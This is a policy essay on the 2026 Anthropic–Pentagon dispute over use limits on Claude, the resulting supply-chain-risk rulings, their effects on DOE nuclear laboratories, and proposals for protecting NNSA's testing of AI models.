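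A proof checker cannot verify that an equation is the right one for a weapon component, or that someone put the right measurement into it. If a model uses a sphere's diameter where the formula needs its radius, the volume comes out eight times too large even though the arithmetic is correct. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery* (2026) found mistakes of this sort in data analysis. In physics, models retrieved correct equations but matched them to the wrong variables, units or physical roles. The rate of such errors was 14.5%, the highest of any field the benchmark covered.

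This part of the warning still applies, and better mathematics alone won't change that. Validation would catch many of these errors, because a volume eight times too large should disagree badly with an experiment. But it would catch fewer when the error is small or the data are missing.

The older warning may still apply to some models that weapons scientists use. The recent advances in mathematics came from much newer systems than o3 on Venado or Llama 3.3, the first model on Livermore's classified service. In the *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery* tests, Llama 3.3 was in a group of smaller models whose rate of variable errors often exceeded 30%. Unless the laboratories have since replaced these models, their scientists should check the models' arithmetic as well as the physics.

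## Who sets the limits on use?

A developer is often the first to know what its model gets wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons, giving unreliability as one of its reasons. It also refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The order covered DOE and its laboratories, although the dispute was about the Pentagon's contracts.

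### Any lawful use, or a right to refuse

The Pentagon wants its AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and the best argument for this is accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and pays for the weapons, and courts can stop officials who break the law, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. A supplier that forbids a lawful use is overruling people with a much better claim to decide. For example, Congress funds the warhead programmes every year, so a developer that helped Livermore with one warhead and refused to help with the next would be making nuclear policy on a small scale.

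The Pentagon also makes the practical argument that commanders can't foresee every emergency when they sign a contract and can't renegotiate it in the middle of one. If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer would need to know which model was inside a piece of software to know what the software was allowed to do. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the Pentagon, called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

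Developers reply that they know how their models fail. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes an email in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models and were not "second-guessing" the military. Anthropic also argued that the law lags behind the technology. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before a machine could read and combine records on millions of people, so some surveillance may be lawful only because nobody expected it to be possible. In practice, "lawful" also tends to mean whatever the government's lawyers approve, and very few outsiders can challenge them on classified work.

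Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that punishing a company for setting conditions on use discourages others from speaking frankly to the government about how it should use their products, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on more than their public language suggested. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon should simply cancel the contract, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

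The accountability argument is a strong reason for the government to turn down a contract with limits it dislikes, but a much weaker reason to punish the company, because a company that declines to sell something hasn't taken a decision away from voters. That would change if every frontier developer refused the same use, since their refusals would amount to a veto. But by February 2026 the Pentagon had other companies willing to accept its terms.

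### What developers allow on nuclear weapons work

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid ordinary customers to use their models to develop nuclear weapons, so a weapons laboratory needs different terms. OpenAI described some of its terms in January 2025, when it agreed to put a model on Venado. The company said it would support the laboratories' nuclear security work "with careful and selective review of use cases", and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

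OpenAI's promise to review uses could mean anything from a veto to an occasional conversation. OpenAI did not say who would carry out the review, whether they could refuse a use, or what would happen if the laboratory disagreed. It described the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, which does not obviously include designing a new warhead or making an existing one cheaper to build. A reviewer would also have to learn what the scientist was working on, and a clearance alone does not give an OpenAI employee the need-to-know required for access.

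Anthropic has been open about accepting some nuclear work. When it extended Claude to all of Livermore in 2025, it listed nuclear deterrence first among the research areas that would benefit. But it has apparently not published a rule that distinguishes maintaining old warheads from designing new ones.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude to employ weapons, nuclear or conventional, without human involvement. This limit covers firing weapons, not designing them, so Anthropic could keep it and still help a physicist at Livermore.

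| Developer | Nuclear laboratory work | Terms with the Pentagon, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supports it, with selective review of uses | Any lawful purpose for unclassified work; a separate classified agreement with stated safety principles |
| Anthropic | Lists nuclear deterrence research at Livermore | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| Google | No comparable public statement | Any lawful purpose for unclassified work |
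| xAI | No comparable public statement | Any lawful purpose for unclassified work; also a deal for classified systems |

The Pentagon column relies mainly on what officials told reporters, and Google, OpenAI and xAI did not respond to requests for comment from The Philadelphia Inquirer's source. OpenAI's classified agreement came just after Trump's order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force" and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, which sound very much like Anthropic's two limits. He added that the Pentagon already reflects these principles in law and policy. That may be the important difference, because Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law said, whereas a limit that only restates current policy may disappear when the policy changes.

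Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts applies only to his department. DOE can still agree to narrower terms with OpenAI, and whether it has done so is not public.

These limits are hard to enforce on a closed network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's military limits were purely contractual, because the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. OpenAI is in much the same position with its model on Venado, which it can't withdraw without the laboratory's help. A developer has to rely on the customer to follow the agreed limits, and the developer's main sanction is to refuse to supply the next model.

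### From contract talks to a blacklist

The talks began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made "any lawful use" a general requirement for the Pentagon's AI contracts.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, reportedly asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile headed for the United States. According to a defence official's summary, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

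Michael later gave the court a similar version. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of the company's limits. The newspaper account puts the missile conversation in January. There may have been two conversations, or one of the dates may be wrong, and there is no public transcript.

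Even in the Pentagon's version of the exchange, Amodei did not refuse. Relying on a phone call would be unworkable with a missile half an hour away, and the Pentagon was right to reject that arrangement if Anthropic proposed it. But the obvious solution was to write missile defence into the contract as a permitted use, which Anthropic says it had already accepted. The exchange is better evidence that the two sides distrusted each other than that they really disagreed about missile defence.

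The distrust also grew because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

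Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said that if the company refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

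Amodei refused publicly on February 26. A little over an hour before the deadline the next day, Trump posted his order on social media for every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, although the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted a directive for his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. He also forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

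Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer nonetheless ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, because one of the laws allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

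| | Law of 2011 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of act | Sabotage, malicious insertion or other subversion | Also manipulation |
| Systems or purchases affected by Hegseth's designation | Pentagon national security systems | Pentagon procurements that the law covers |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
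| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin decided that the 2011 law deals with covert acts such as planting malicious code, not with a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. For example, it had not seriously considered milder measures, and Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment even though the rules gave that job to the intelligence under secretary. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment.

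Besides the designation, Lin ruled on Trump's order to the civilian agencies. She found that eight of them, including DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had broken the law by ending their use of Claude to comply with it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

In Washington, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, which defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. On free speech, the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic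 because it rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from surrounding words such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" requires deception. She wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

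Henderson has the better argument about the consequences. Developers train all their frontier models to refuse some requests, including requests for help with nuclear weapons. Taken literally, the majority's reading would let an official treat a refusal as manipulation that denies the government a function, even if the developer had openly announced that refusal. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary, but the majority accepted that finding here without looking closely at alternatives.

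The rulings don't formally contradict each other. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2011 law. But the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude. The designation under the 2018 law has been in force throughout, because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

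### Where the rulings leave the Department of Energy

The appeals court's decision concerns Pentagon purchases. The notice that Anthropic (2026) quoted in its petition covered the use of its products in that department's procurements. DOE makes its own purchases, so the designation does not stop it from buying Claude for a laboratory. But the 2018 law gives the same power to the heads of other agencies. The energy secretary has not announced a similar finding, though he could make one and rely on the majority's broad reading to defend it.

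Lin's ruling covers DOE, but it protects Anthropic only from Trump's order and from further retaliation. DOE has no duty to buy Claude, renew a licence or continue a project. It may drop the product because another is cheaper or better, or even because it dislikes the contract terms, as long as it isn't punishing the company for its speech. Those motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Hegseth and Trump made Lin's task easier by announcing their motives on social media, but another official could probably achieve much the same result by quietly declining to renew.

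The government can also appeal. It had already appealed the preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

Laboratories that do research for the Pentagon as well as for DOE face a further complication. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, including work for other federal agencies. If the government takes the same view of the surviving designation, a laboratory may be able to use Claude on a DOE fusion project but not on a Pentagon-funded one. Scientists who work on both would need to track which files Claude had helped produce.

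### What happened to Claude at the laboratories

In early March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. DOE has apparently not published the results. NNSA also told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using an Anthropic model, and it sent the company stop-work orders.

Livermore depends on NNSA for most of its funding, so the pause must have affected at least some of its use of Claude. It is unclear whether Livermore closed the accounts of all 10,000 staff or only stopped particular projects. The laboratory has offered its scientists a version of Claude as an agent, but it is unclear from the public record whether it kept the service running throughout or stopped it and restored it after the March injunction.

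Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory belongs to DOE's Office of Science, so NNSA's instruction did not apply there. On March 3, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update* (Van Every, 2026) directed staff to the latest information about using Claude "in light of recent federal direction". It is unclear from this public notice whether the laboratory had cut off access. The *CBorg* page, which describes the laboratory's AI portal, lists Claude as an available model. But it also lists older models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, so it may not have been updated since the order.

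Idaho National Laboratory had only a pilot, in which staff used Claude for coding and other tasks. FedScoop found the pilot in the government's inventory of AI projects when Trump issued his order. Neither DOE nor the laboratory appears to have said publicly what happened to it.

The order also affected laboratories that were about to start using Claude. Brookhaven's computing department was still buying Claude for Government in February. According to a message on a Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026) mailing list, staff could expect it in March, free until August. The free period probably came from the government-wide deal that offered Claude to each agency for $1 a year. The General Services Administration (GSA) ended that deal on the day of Trump's order.

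Lin's March 26 injunction restored the legal position of February 27. GSA withdrew its announcement and said it would make Anthropic's models available again. DOE was then free to do the same, so the interruption at a laboratory could have been as short as about three and a half weeks, but its maximum length is unknown.

By October, Anthropic was openly contributing to the Genesis Mission. The White House announced the company's $150 million pledge of access and credits less than two weeks after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

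The pledge was a donation, so DOE did not have to award Anthropic a contract. Neither side has published the use policy that comes with the credits, or said whether weapons laboratories can spend them on weapons research. The timing suggests that the administration did not really regard Claude as too dangerous for government scientists. Or Lin's ruling may have left officials with no lawful way to exclude Anthropic while accepting credits from ten other companies.

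### Whether NNSA still tests Claude

NNSA's red teaming of Claude probably stopped in March 2026, though the evidence is indirect. The court record contains NNSA's stop-work orders to Anthropic, but Lin did not say which projects they covered. An instruction to pause all funded work that used an Anthropic model would naturally include tests of that model, unless NNSA made an exception.

Stop-work orders usually last up to 90 days, while the government decides whether to end the contract. The injunction came well before the 90 days were up, so NNSA could have resumed the tests in the spring. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed that the tests resumed. Anthropic published no nuclear results for its September model, but classified tests might not appear in a public document.

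Stopping the tests would have achieved nothing that Trump or Hegseth said they wanted. They objected to a supplier's influence over military operations, and testing Claude with questions about implosion gives Anthropic no such influence. The public could still use Claude throughout the dispute, so halting the tests would have left the government knowing less about the model without reducing any danger from it.

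The government's treatment of Anthropic's hacking models was just as inconsistent. Lin cites reports that in April the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency no longer had access to a later version. NSA is part of the Pentagon, so its exposure to the dispute is less surprising than NNSA's.

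A developer could also use tests as leverage. Anthropic's work with NNSA was voluntary, so the company could have refused to provide its next model until the Pentagon backed down. There is no sign that it did so. Even without threats, a developer that hopes to sell to the laboratories has a reason to avoid arguments with the agency that tests its models, and an agency whose scientists depend on a model has a reason not to find anything too alarming.

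### How to protect the tests

NNSA could sign agreements with developers that cover only testing. Such an agreement would give NNSA's experts each new model before release, including a version without refusals, and let them test it again after the developer trains it further. It would also bar either side from suspending the tests because of a dispute over purchases or permitted uses. The Commerce Department's agreements with five developers show that the government can examine models without becoming a customer.

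This would be cheap and quick, but a president could still order NNSA to stop. The tests would also need secure computers and people with clearances, and the Pentagon has some influence over these. One of its agencies granted Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and could presumably reconsider it. NNSA would be less exposed to that influence if it ran the tests on its own computers with its own staff and the company only supplied the model.

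Buying from several developers protects laboratory work against the loss of a supplier better than it protects testing. A Livermore scientist who loses Claude can switch to another company's model and will probably lose some time but not the project. NNSA can learn almost nothing about Claude by testing OpenAI's model. Competition also may not preserve a choice of limits, because if every agency required developers to allow "any lawful use", the laboratories could have five suppliers with identical terms.

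Congress could best protect testing by passing a law that requires NNSA to test every model above a certain level of capability and developers to provide those models. President Biden assigned this work to NNSA in a memorandum, which a later president can ignore or replace. A statute would be harder to set aside during a dispute with one company, especially if NNSA had to tell the relevant congressional committees whenever it stopped a test.

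The Trump administration would probably oppose a compulsory test, because its scheme for examining models before release is voluntary and explicitly not a licensing requirement. Congress could partly address this objection by requiring access without giving NNSA the power to delay a release. The requirement would not bind a foreign company that publishes an open-weight model, but NNSA can download that model without permission.

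Congress would also have to limit what officials may do with a model they receive for testing. An agency that holds a powerful model with its refusals removed might be tempted to use it for something the developer had refused to allow. Developers would have good reason to resist a testing law that didn't clearly ban this. They would also want the law to ban officials from withholding or threatening tests to win a contract dispute, and the same rule should apply to developers.

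Legislation will take time, if it comes at all, so NNSA should begin with separate agreements. A law on testing would not settle the argument over use, but Congress could narrow that argument by writing some limits into law. A defence official said in February that a human would remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, which Anthropic also wanted, but this is only department policy. If it became law, a contract for any lawful use would automatically include that limit. For warhead research, a more modest step would be for DOE and OpenAI to publish the criteria for the "selective review" that OpenAI promised in 2025, which they could do without disclosing any Restricted Data.
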